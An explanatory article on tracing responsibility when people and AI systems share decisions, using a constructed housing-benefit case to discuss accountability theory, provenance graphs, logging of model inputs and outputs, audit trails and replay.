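# Reconstructing who did what in decisions shared by people and AI systems

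## How a decision passes through people and AI systems

When a public body, hospital or bank uses AI to help make a decision, several systems and several people usually handle the case before the decision takes effect. For example, one model scores the case, another summarizes the file, an employee reviews the recommendation, another employee approves it, and a program carries it out. If the decision is wrong, someone has to work out what each person and system contributed. This work resembles accident investigation in aviation or medicine, and it depends on the records that people and systems made at the time.

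A *decision pipeline* is the whole sequence of AI systems, other software and people that a decision passes through. Each person, team or system in it is a *link*, which receives something, acts on it and passes on a result. A *handoff* is the point where one link's output becomes the next link's input. The *responsibility chain* is the account of which link did what, on what information and with what authority, up to the final decision.

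A score is a number that a statistical model computes from data about a case, often by comparison with past cases. It takes effect through a filter, which is software that sends cases scoring above a threshold to a reviewer and lets the others through. Whoever chose that threshold may have done so years earlier and may never see a case. A summary saves the reviewer time, but a reviewer who doesn't open the file will miss whatever the summary omits. The reviewer then accepts the recommendation or departs from it, which is called an *override*. An approver confirms the reviewer's decision, sometimes in a batch with many others. The software that carries out the decision, for example by stopping a payment or locking an account, may check only that an approval exists. At most of these handoffs, the result is passed on without the reasons for it.

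### The benefits case

The following example is constructed; no such claimant, council or vendor exists.

A tenant receives housing benefit from a local council. Her file contains a letter correcting her address. A vendor's model, using an outdated address record, gives her claim a risk score of 83 out of 100. The threshold is 70, so the claim goes to review with a recommendation to stop the benefit. A language model summarises the file for the caseworker and omits the letter. The caseworker accepts the recommendation after 40 seconds. A supervisor approves it in a batch of 25, and the payment system stops the benefit, although the tenant was entitled to it all along. Her complaint arrives seven months later.

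These facts do not show what the caseworker looked at in those 40 seconds, or whether he could have opened the full file.

Each part of the case has a real counterpart. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British ministry responsible for benefits, runs a risk model for housing benefit, and its *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative frequently asked questions* (2021) answers local authorities' questions about the model. According to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), two-thirds of the claims that the system marked as potentially high risk over three years were legitimate. Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that obtained the figures, reports in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) that two-thirds of high-risk cases in the pilot were receiving the wrong amount. The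 flags over those three years led to reviews of people's claims. In the constructed case, a payment is also stopped.

Officials also use summaries written by language models. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Decision-makers who had the summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less per case on the transcripts. The summaries gave no references back to the transcript. Specialists checked every summary before use and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation found no effect on the quality of decisions, but the pilot could show little about how decision-makers handle faulty summaries, because the specialists had already removed those they judged faulty.

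The tool was in use in asylum casework by June 2026, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing that argues its use could be unlawful. The responsible minister stated in a written parliamentary answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), that decision-makers must read all the evidence. Only a record of the individual case can show whether a given decision-maker had time to fulfil that duty.

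The late complaint is also typical of what reaches the public. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents from a public database and found that internal monitoring had detected 24 of them. Journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders uncovered the remaining 95%. The database probably misses many faults that organisations catch and repair quietly, so the true share uncovered by outsiders is likely lower.

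### Four things called responsibility

Someone who asks who was responsible for stopping the tenant's benefit may mean any of four things.

*Causal contribution* is the part a link played in causing the outcome. Both people and software can contribute. In the benefits case, the scoring model, the language model, the caseworker, the supervisor and the payment system all contributed, as did whoever left the address record uncorrected.

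A *duty* is something a role requires of its holder before anything has gone wrong. A caseworker normally has a duty to weigh the evidence, and a supervisor to check the caseworker's work. A language model has no duties. If anyone had a duty to find out whether the summaries leave out letters, it was the manager who put the tool into use, and that manager may never have heard of the tenant.

*Answerability* is a relationship between two parties, which Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, calls the actor and the forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify his or her conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences. Publishing information does not meet this definition, because no particular forum has to examine it. The council's director might have to answer to an ombudsman for the stopped benefit even if the director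 never handled the claim.

*Blame* is the judgement that someone acted wrongly, and *liability* is exposure to a legal consequence such as a penalty or an order to pay. The law sometimes imposes liability without fault, so the council might owe the tenant compensation even if no employee deserved a reprimand.

So in one case the language model may have contributed to the outcome, a manager may have neglected a duty, the director may have to answer and the council may have to pay. The public, meanwhile, may blame the caseworker. Separating these roles is a problem. Thompson (2014) argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that contributing to an outcome and having to answer for it need to go together, because incentives are less likely to work when they are aimed at people who could not have acted differently.

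### Many hands, missing control and misplaced blame

Decades earlier, the political theorist Thompson (1980) had described the underlying difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* as the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it becomes hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson (2014) adds that people who share in a harm are less likely to see their own part in it. A leader who publicly "takes responsibility" usually suffers little, and the search for anyone else responsible often ends there. Even after everyone has received a fair share of blame, the damage may exceed the sum of those shares.

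The problem of many hands gets worse over time, because officials set rules and move on before the effects appear. An organisation's conduct is therefore often, in Bovens's phrase, a product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The threshold of 70 could easily be one of these orphaned decisions. Bovens describes four ways in which a forum can deal with the problem. It can hold to account the organisation, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each official in proportion to their contribution. He considers the last, individual accountability, morally far more adequate than making the top official or any chosen member answer for everything. It is also the only one of the four that requires a record of who did what.

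Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, object that conclusions about a shortfall of individual responsibility "in principle" are drawn too quickly, mainly because of the method used to reach them. Thompson concedes part of this. He notes that nobody may count as the cause of "the environmental harm from a massive oil spill", but that a narrower description, such as the failure to take the usual precautions in drilling the well, may well lead to particular people. Similarly, many people contributed to the tenant losing her benefit, but probably only a few contributed to her address record staying the same after her letter arrived. On this view, much of the many-hands problem is a lack of information, and better records would reduce it.

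For some machines, records might not help to establish who was responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manual transfers control from the maker to the operator, who is then responsible for normal use, while the maker is responsible for defects. Matthias argues that a learning machine upsets this arrangement because its programmer does not write the rules by which it acts. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, and a system that goes on learning in use will change after it leaves the maker and must make errors to improve. Human supervision fails where the machine has better information or works too fast. Matthias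 adds that society will not give up such machines, so some harms will remain for which nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible. One of his examples is a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour.

People who build AI systems raise a similar worry. An engineer in the interview study *No One to Blame* (2026) found it hard to identify one accountable person because the systems are probabilistic.

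Matthias's argument only partly fits the benefits case. It applies to the language model's omission of the letter, because nobody wrote a rule telling the model to leave it out. But the score came from an old address, which is an ordinary data fault, and the better information was in the council's own file.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, rejects the idea of a responsibility gap and holds that many people are responsible. He argues that a person is morally answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if she caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against that kind of harm. In an example he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck and still owes the family an account. Kiener extends this to the engineers, testers, regulators and users of an AI system, since even a tiny contribution to the harm is enough.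 By this reasoning, the caseworker, the supervisor and the vendor's engineers could all owe the tenant an explanation.

Kiener grants that most philosophers do not recognise this as a form of moral responsibility. He offers it as the best explanation of cases like the lorry driver's and does not claim to prove it. It also does not quite refute Matthias, because it can be unfair to blame people for something they could not control, even if they owe an explanation for it. A review can proceed on that basis because it needs people's explanations.

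Blame can also fall on a person who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator for the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, and the instrument the operators relied on gave a misleading reading, but the headlines were about human error. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though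 not yet on that aircraft, but American coverage concentrated on the pilots.

More recent writing applies the idea to AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a nurse who takes the blame for failing to catch a medical chatbot's dangerous recommendation. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) links the concept to rubber-stamp human review, as when an operator approves a category with no way to check it. Spending forty seconds on a claim or giving 25 approvals at once looks much like rubber-stamping.

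The crumple zone concept is weakest when the people blamed may have been partly at fault. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse and that the Air France pilots had enough information to react. She also gives a counterexample. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, delivered massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer was blamed, not the technicians. Her evidence comes largely from press coverage and official reports, and she leaves legal liability aside. This material shows where blame went in a few famous accidents, but experiments are needed to learn how people generally divide it. We can call the caseworker a crumple zone only if we already know how much control he had. If the full file was one click away and he had time to read it, the label excuses too much.

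### What a review has to find out

The disputes above are repeatedly about what a link knew and what it was free to do. These matter because, under Thompson's criteria, a person is responsible for an outcome to the extent that her acts or omissions helped cause it and she acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. A review therefore has to establish what each link received, what information was within its reach at the time, what it had authority to do, what it did and why. For software, "why" means the inputs, settings and instructions that produced the output. The bare facts of the benefits case answer few of these questions.

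| Link | What it received | What it could have known | What it had authority to do | What it did, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring model | The out-of-date address record | Open: did it have access to the letter or a newer record? | Open: could it mark a claim as uncertain? | Scored the claim 83. Open: how much did the address add? |
| Language model | The file. Open: did the letter reach it as readable text? | The corrected address, if the letter was readable | Open: what did its instructions permit it to omit? | Omitted the letter. Open: why? |
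| Caseworker | The recommendation and a summary without the letter | Open: could he open the full file, and did he have time? | Open: could he override, and at what cost to himself? | Accepted after 40 seconds. Open: why? |
| Supervisor | A batch of 25 | Open: what did the screen show about each claim? | Open: could one claim come out of the batch? | Approved the batch. Open: on what check? |
| Payment system | The approval | Open: did it have any data beyond the approval? | Open: could it delay or query a stop? | Stopped the money after the approval |

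The quickest review would name only the supervisor, who was the last person to approve. That might be enough for punishment, but it would be almost useless for learning. If the council warned or replaced the supervisor, the address record would still be wrong, the language model would still leave out letters, and the next supervisor would receive the same batches. People also speak less freely when they could lose their job over what they say, which is one reason aviation separates safety investigations from liability proceedings.

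Naming nobody is no better. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame, and it attributed much of the failure to a lack of imagination. Thompson objects that its report does not identify the people who failed to share information, so anyone who wanted to redesign the system could not tell which posts to change. He wants the information for redesigning roles, and says expressly that punishment is not the purpose. Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism adviser, complained that senior officials had not taken the threat seriously, and also that his own office had lost its regular access to the president. The remedy depends on whether the officials neglected their duty or that loss of access kept the warnings from them. Similarly, the caseworker's 40 seconds could reflect carelessness, or a daily quota that left no time for more.

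## Mapping the chain and linking its records

When the tenant complains, seven months after the decision, the council can work only with the records that already exist. The vendor may hold some of the records it needs and the casework system others, and some were never made. An organisation can prevent much of this by mapping its decision pipeline before anything goes wrong and checking that someone could later connect each step's record to the next.

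### Drawing the pipeline

The drawing is easiest to make backwards, starting from the action that affects somebody.

1. Write down the action, here the stopped payment, and the person or system that carries it out.
2. Find out what that link needs before it can act, and which link supplies it. Repeat this until the inputs come from outside, as a claim form or a letter does.
3. Name an owner for each link, meaning the person who can change how it works. The caseworker uses the review screen but probably doesn't own it.
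4. For each handoff, list what crosses it and what stays behind. In the benefits case the score crosses, and the address behind it may not.
5. Write down what record each link leaves, who holds it and which identifier it carries. The blanks are the useful part, because there is still time to fill them.
6. Follow a few closed cases through the drawing, and correct it wherever they took another route.

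Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, warn that written workflows tend to differ from what happens day to day, so an organisation has to record what people do in practice. The council's manual might require a supervisor to check each claim, while in real cases the supervisor checks them in batches of 25.

### What to record at each stage

A drawing like this begins with the data and ends with the payment, so it leaves out the people who bought the model or chose the threshold. Cobbe and colleagues include them in a four-stage framework called *reviewability*. They derive it from English administrative law, under which courts generally examine how a public body reached its decision rather than whether the outcome was right. A process is reviewable if its records allow someone to assess both a single decision and the process as a whole.

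*Commissioning* covers everything that brings the system into existence, and managers are the main actors. They should keep records of the system's purpose and justification, any impact assessment and what they changed because of it, the tender documents, the contract and their checks on the supplier. In the benefits case, a reviewer would look here to find out who decided that a model should score claims at all.

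*Model building* is mostly the developers' work. Their records should show where the data came from, how they handled missing values, which stand-in measures they chose, how they trained the model and the test results. Developers should also record how they defined success, since that choice is open to dispute. A reviewer of the benefits case would want to know whether anyone had tested the model on outdated addresses.

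*Decision-making* has three steps. For deployment, the records include operating procedures, staff training and how the systems fit together. For use, they include inputs, outputs, software versions, times, what the screen showed and what the person did. For consequences, they cover how the organisation announced the decision, what action followed and any later quality check.

*Investigation* covers audits and disclosures. Auditors record why and how they looked, what they found and what changed as a result. The organisation also records what it disclosed, to whom and on what basis.

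Cobbe and colleagues propose that recorded information should be accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to those who will have to judge it. Recording everything creates privacy risks and can make the relevant facts hard to find, but incomplete records can make a fault appear to lie in the wrong place. They also describe "unwitting opacity", which arises when nobody thinks to record an organisational fact because it doesn't seem to matter. The size of a supervisor's batch could easily be such a fact. They offer their framework as a guide to where to look and leave open exactly what a given system should log.

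### The benefits case as a graph

Good records from all four stages may still be unconnected. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, propose connecting them by following the data. Decision provenance is information about the data flows that led to a decision, the decision's effects, and the people and organisations involved. An investigator can use it to trace a bad decision back to a faulty source, or to trace a faulty source forward to the decisions it affected. If the vendor's address data had gone out of date for other tenants too, the council could find the claims that the model had scored using the outdated addresses.

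PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides a common format for such records. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its three basic types. An *entity* is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects, such as a letter or a score. An *activity* occurs over a period of time and acts on entities. An *agent* bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity, and may be a person, an organisation or running software.

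The graph relies mainly on four relations: an activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity, an activity *was associated with* an agent, and one agent *acted on behalf of* another. In the last case, the agent being represented keeps some responsibility for the result. "Responsibility" is much looser here than duty, answerability or blame, so a graph can list the language model as an agent without implying that it owes anyone an explanation.

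The table shows the graph of the benefits case, with one activity in each row, on the assumption that the council itself runs the filter and the language model.

| Activity | Used | Generated | Was associated with | Which acted on behalf of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Outdated address record, other data on the claim | Score of 83 | Scoring model | The vendor, itself acting for the council |
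| Filtering | Score of 83, threshold of 70 | Recommendation to stop | Filter software | The council |
| Summarising | Case file | Summary without the letter | Language model | The council |
| Reviewing | Recommendation, summary | Acceptance | Caseworker | The council |
| Approving | Acceptance, with 24 others | Batch approval | Supervisor | The council |
| Stopping | Batch approval | Stop on the payment | Payment system | The council |

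The arrows in a PROV graph point from the future to the past, as Gil and Miles (2013) explain in *PROV Model Primer*, so a reviewer can start at the stopped payment and follow them. The stopping activity used the batch approval. The approving activity generated that approval and used the caseworker's acceptance. The reviewing activity generated the acceptance and used both the recommendation and the summary, so the path forks. One branch runs from the recommendation to the filter, then to the score of 83, and then to the outdated address record, which is ten relations away from the stopped payment.

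The other branch runs from the summary to the case file, which contains the letter. PROV also has a relation called *derivation*, which requires that one entity affected another. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes a colour and never applies it. The painting activity used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. Similarly, if the language model received the letter as readable text and left it out of the summary, the summarising activity used the letter, but the summary does not derive from it. If the letter was an unreadable scan, the activity may never have used it. These two faults need different repairs, and a reader can distinguish them in the graph only if the log lists each document in the file separately.

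The graph also doesn't show that someone should have updated the address record from the letter, because PROV relations describe only what happened. One way round this is to attach a *plan*, a PROV entity that sets out the steps an agent intended to take. If the graph includes the council's procedure for incoming post as a plan, a reviewer can compare it with the activities that took place and see that one is missing.

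In *PROV-AGENT*, one working system of this kind, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extended PROV to include prompts, responses and the model's settings. They applied it to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, where a language model helps choose the settings for each layer. Each choice influences the next, so one error can spread through the whole part, and the graph lets engineers trace a bad layer back to the prompt and data behind it. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was unfinished. The laboratory also controlled nearly the whole pipeline, apart from a language model in the cloud, so a council that depends on vendors has a harder task.

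### One identifier through every handoff

The graph looks easy to build because the case is invented. In a real council, each row of the table might come from a different log, and someone would have to work out which entries belong together.

The simplest solution is to create an identifier when the process starts and pass it along at every handoff. Each link records the identifier in its own log, along with the time, its own step number and the number of the step that supplied its input. A reviewer can then search every log for that identifier and use the step numbers to put the entries in order. This is safer than sorting them by time, because the clocks of separate systems may not be synchronized. The claim number is not enough, since a model may score the same claim many times, and the reviewer needs to know which score the caseworker saw.

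Records can be linked even when the parties use different naming schemes. In Gil and Miles's example, a blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. The newspaper, a chart company and a government agency each label their records in their own way. But the chart company's record includes the agency's identifier for the dataset, so the blogger can trace the chart back to its source. If two parties have described the same thing under different names, someone can also add a PROV statement linking the two descriptions.

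The join can break in several ordinary places, including batch approval. If the supervisor's log has a single entry for the batch and doesn't list its claims, nobody can connect the approval to the tenant. PROV has a type for batches like this, the *collection*, whose members are themselves entities. Listing all 25 claims restores the join, but it doesn't show that the supervisor looked at any of them.

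Copied text causes a less visible break. Suppose a caseworker pastes two sentences from a language model's summary into a case note. The summary's identifier isn't copied with them, so a later reader thinks the caseworker wrote them. The casework system could prevent this by storing a reference to the summary, including its version, with the pasted text.

A supplier may also drop the identifier. For example, the council may send a claim under its own number and receive a score under another number or none. The council can keep the records linked by writing both numbers into one log entry when the score arrives. Otherwise, a reviewer has to match records by name, date and score, which fails if the model scores the same claim twice in a day.

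A council can test all this with little effort by having someone pick a recent decision at random and try to trace the payment back to the source data using only the logs.

### When the chain crosses organisations

The vendor's part of the graph is harder to obtain. Singh and colleagues note that an organisation usually can't see data beyond its own boundary. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes an "accountability horizon", beyond which an organisation sees little because it has no contract with the companies there. The council might know its vendor but not who supplies the vendor's data.

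The legal duty to explain a decision often falls on an organisation that lacks the evidence. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, observe that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or the later processing. Suppliers also update and replace their models. A council with logs like these could prove that the score was 83, but not which version of the model produced it.

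Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes a personnel department that uses an application built on another company's model. The department must be able to explain to a rejected applicant the main elements of its decision, but it depends on what the companies further up the chain disclose.

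The law sometimes treats an earlier step in the chain as the decision itself. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned credit scores that a German agency, SCHUFA, calculated for others to use. The law firm Matheson explains in *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The court therefore treated the scoring as automated decision-making, reasoning that treating it only as preparation would leave a gap in legal protection. A map that labels a step a "recommendation" should therefore also give the share of cases in which the reviewer departs from it.

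*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation using a system may be unaware of its risks: suppliers keep information confidential, suppliers have not noticed the risk themselves, or the risk arises only when their products interact. The benefits case fits the third reason. An outdated address does less harm if the summary mentions the letter, and an incomplete summary does less harm if the score is right. Neither supplier could have found the combined risk by testing only its own product.

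Outsiders have even more difficulty tracing a decision. In recruitment, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), applicants rarely learn the scoring method or threshold, and regulators check documents and audit reports instead of the systems. Much of that evidence comes from the parties whose conduct is in question. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and intellectual property law protected it.

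The best time to deal with this is before signing the contract. Cobbe and colleagues recommend that buyers secure the means to audit suppliers or to compel them to provide information. EU data protection law already requires some of this, as Singh and colleagues point out, because an organisation's contract with a company that processes personal data for it must provide for audits. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) suggests that public buyers require an export of records with every release, reproducible evaluations, and updated tests after an incident. It offers these clauses as templates and does not claim that anyone has adopted them.

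For the scoring model, the council would want the vendor to return the council's identifier with every score, along with the model version and the date of the address data. The vendor should also announce updates in advance and hand over the stored inputs within a fixed time after an incident. The council should keep these records identifiable as the vendor's account. PROV supports this with the *bundle*, a named set of provenance records with its own author and date.

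A contract binds the vendor but not the vendor's suppliers, unless it requires the vendor to pass the same terms on. It cannot recover a record that nobody made, and a small council may have little bargaining power against a large provider. There is no standard mechanism for auditing or tracing across AI supply chains, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), so each buyer may have to specify its own.

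### Does a graph show why?

A complete graph would show that the caseworker used the summary and accepted the recommendation, but not why he accepted it. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) raises this problem for research computing, where ordinary provenance can record that one task used another's output but does not explain why the process took that path.

PROV can record the reason for an activity. Any activity can carry *attributes*, which are named pieces of extra information, so the council could attach a reason to the review just as it attaches a start time. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* recommends recording the model's state, the input, the decision rule, the resulting action and its consequences together. For the filter, this would be a full explanation, because 83 is above 70 and the rule sends such claims to review. The explanation is less complete for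 people. Singh and colleagues accept that software cannot observe what employees think or intend, so somebody has to enter it by hand. The entry then records the reason the caseworker gave, which may not be the reason he acted.

A sincere reason can also be a bad one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish what influenced a decision from what supported it, because false information can cause an action without justifying it. They propose adding relations for support and contradiction to the graph. In the benefits case, the outdated address influenced the score, and the letter contradicted the address. A graph with both relations would show the conflict, but only if a person or program had compared the two documents. These techniques are new, and Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that tests the complete chain in their survey of 71 works on AI agents.

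So the objection holds for graphs built from system logs alone. It is much weaker when people write down their reasons before they know the outcome, and a graph can at least show which decisions have no recorded reason.

### A name on every decision

Provenance records can already show who did what. In an Open Provenance demonstration, the record of a loan-scoring system yields a plain statement that one data engineer selected and split the data and fitted the model, and that a manager approved it. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose requiring that every consequential decision involving advanced AI have a named person who owns it, and that the record exist before anyone acts. They write mainly about the companies that build the most capable models, but extend the rule to banks, hospitals and ministries.

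They want to prevent committees from obscuring who made a decision, which is the problem of many hands again. They apply the same reasoning to AI agents that keep running on old instructions, and would give each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date. The threshold of 70, which has no owner, is a similar standing instruction, and an expiry date would force someone to review it.

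The named person could become a scapegoat. A council could comply by printing the supervisor's name on all 25 approvals, which would create the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. Rosenbacke and colleagues anticipate this. They say that the name is not there to make one person answer for an institution's failure, and that the record must also preserve the wider chain of evidence and objections, including earlier decisions that made the final one likely. They say any later review should judge the decision on what was known at the time, not on how it turned out. They admit that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, and cite the surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients.

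These are good conditions, but nobody has shown that organisations would keep to them. The paper draws its support from fifty older mechanisms, such as referees and bank supervisors, which its authors call principles, not proof. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

The proposal is most convincing if the record attaches names to activities instead of outcomes. In the benefits case, it would then name whoever chose the threshold, whoever put the summaries into use, whoever maintained the address record, the caseworker and the supervisor. By Rosenbacke and colleagues' own definition of control, each of them must have been able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop it and reverse it. If the supervisor's screen showed only a list of 25 claim numbers and a single button, she fails that test, and the record should also name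 whoever designed the batch.

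## Recording what the AI system received and returned

Besides identifying the manager who put the summaries into use, investigators need to know what the language model received on the day it omitted the tenant's letter. A language model normally keeps no record of a request after answering it, and the instructions and data it is given change, so the log has to capture all of this while the system runs. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for AI agents, which are models that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps. The paper argues for recording all network traffic, because a software framework may log only part of it.

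### What to record, field by field

Without the exact model version and settings, nobody can tell whether the system that made a mistake is still in use. The model's name isn't enough, because a provider may put a new version behind the same name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes. TRACE, the auditing tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), therefore records both the name requested and the name the provider reports back. The settings include the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of each word is, and the maximum length of the output. A summary could leave out the letter only because it reached that maximum.

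The log also needs the exact instructions the model had at the time. Without them, a reviewer can't tell whether the model disobeyed them by leaving out the letter. If the council had told it to report only changes in income, leaving out the letter would be correct, and the reviewer would need to talk to whoever wrote the instructions.

The input is easy to record incorrectly because the text that reaches the model can differ from the case file. Models accept a limited amount of text, so other software may cut a long file or replace part of it with a summary. Determining whether the model received the letter therefore requires the request as it was sent. TRACE stores that request along with the full context behind it.

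Many systems first search a database and add what they find to the request. For each document retrieved, the log should include an identifier, the text used and the document's date. Investigators need the date to tell whether the system relied on old information when newer information existed, which is the central question about the tenant's address. The time of retrieval doesn't show this, because a system can retrieve a two-year-old record today.

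A *tool call* is a request from the model to other software, for example to look up an address. If the log leaves out the result, nobody can tell whether the model misread a correct answer or repeated a wrong one. When there were no tool calls, the entry should be "none", because a blank could also mean that logging failed.

The log should contain the model's full output, captured before any other program shortens or reformats it. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the model or later software dropped the letter. A scoring model's output is a number, and without it nobody can tell how close the claim came to skipping review. The log should also record the review threshold with every score, because the threshold is kept in a configuration file that someone can edit. Anyone who looks it up seven months later may find a different value and reach the wrong conclusion about whether the claim should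 have gone to review that day.

Finally, the software that displays the result should store what appeared on the next person's screen. Without that record, the council cannot tell whether the caseworker could have noticed anything wrong.

### The two machine entries in the benefits case

The table shows the record the council could have had. The identifiers, dates and settings are made up, and the summary entry assumes that the letter reached the model as readable text. The filter is step 2, and its result is listed with the score.

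| Field | Score | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and time | Run 5512, step 1; 2 March, 02:14 | Run 5512, step 3; 2 March, 09:05 |
| Model and settings | Vendor's risk model, version 3.2 | Version of 14 January, both requested and reported; temperature 0.3; limit of 300 words |
| Instructions | None | Summary instructions, version 6, in full |
| Input as received | Every value used, including the old address | 17 documents as text, nothing cut; the letter is document 12 |
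| Documents and dates | Address record, last updated the previous August | Letter, received 9 January; dates of the other 16 |
| Tool calls | None | None |
| Output | 83 out of 100 | Full text, 240 words, without the letter |
| Threshold and result | 70; sent to review with a recommendation to stop | Not applicable |
| Next person's screen | Recommendation to stop | Summary beside the recommendation; image stored |

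With these entries, a reviewer could establish in a few minutes that the council had the correction seven weeks before the vendor's model used the old address, and that the language model received the letter but left it out. The reviewer would still not know why the language model omitted the letter, or how much the old address added to the score.

### Audit trails and tracing standards

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a three-layer design that connects technical records to the approvals behind them. The first layer captures events from the software that trains, deploys and runs a model. People add other events, such as an approval, a waiver of a normal control or a statement that an evaluation was complete, each with an owner, a rationale and a scope. The second layer stores all the events in one time-ordered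 file, with codes that make later changes detectable. The third lets auditors search the file, for example for everything that happened to one deployment between two dates. Every event has the same core fields: identifier, time, system, actor, event type, model, dataset, deployment and details.

In one of their scenarios, which resembles the benefits case, a vendor's assistant drafts notes of medical visits. Months later, a safety office notices that patients with abnormal test results were followed up late. The trail would show which version and instructions were active and who had approved the rollout, but someone would still have to read the patients' charts.

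The design records approvals better than it records content. In the proof-of-concept Python library that Ojewale and colleagues built, the entries for a live request hold technical details such as the response time, *hashes* of the request and the response, and an optional short preview, which the software can redact by default. A hash is a short code computed from a text. An auditor can use it to check that a stored copy matches the text the model received, but cannot recover the text from it. The council could therefore learn who approved the summaries but could not read the tenant's summary unless it had kept the full text in a more restricted log, which the design allows. Ojewale and colleagues leave the question of how auditors would use such a trail to future research. They also state that a trail gives the order of events but does not explain which events caused others.

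General tracing standards leave out the same material. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software a common vocabulary for reporting how it is running. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has fields for the model requested, the model that answered, the temperature, the seed, the amount of text in and out, and the reason the output ended, such as reaching a length limit. But by default, the software should not record instructions, inputs or outputs, because they are often large and sensitive. Developers can turn this recording on, or store the content elsewhere and put a reference to it in the trace. Even then, the tracing software may shorten the messages.

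The longer field list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* includes only two properties of a retrieved document, an identifier and a relevance score. It has no field for the document's date, a decision threshold or what a person's screen showed, so an organisation has to add those itself. The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved in June 2026 to a separate repository that had no official release by 21 August.

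A council that installed a tracing tool with its default settings would know which model answered, when, and how much text it produced, but could not read the summary. It could not read the summary in a log that covers only the start and end of a run either. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) therefore treats recording each model and tool call as a separate level of logging.

### Running the system again

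*Replay* means running an AI system again on the stored inputs, either unchanged or with one thing altered. One replay is usually enough for an ordinary scoring model, because the same version returns the same score for the same data. A language model may return different outputs for the same input, so one replay may not be enough.

One form of replay reruns the software around the model but gives that software the recorded responses instead of calling the model again. *Chronicle* (2026) used this method on six recorded failures and reproduced each of them identically 20 times. According to *Repair or Resample?* (2026), the recording must be complete, with every request to a model or tool and its response, the order of these exchanges and how they depend on one another, and the task and configuration. Engineers can use this kind of replay to check whether new code around the model would have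 stopped the failure, but not whether the model would make the same mistake again. To find that out, they have to send the stored request to the model again, which *NovaFabric* calls "a new experiment, not a reproduction".

Reruns differ partly because a language model's output is deliberately randomized. The model calculates a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and at temperatures above zero the software picks among them at random. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the *seed*, a number that determines the random draws, removes this variation but not the variation that comes from the server.

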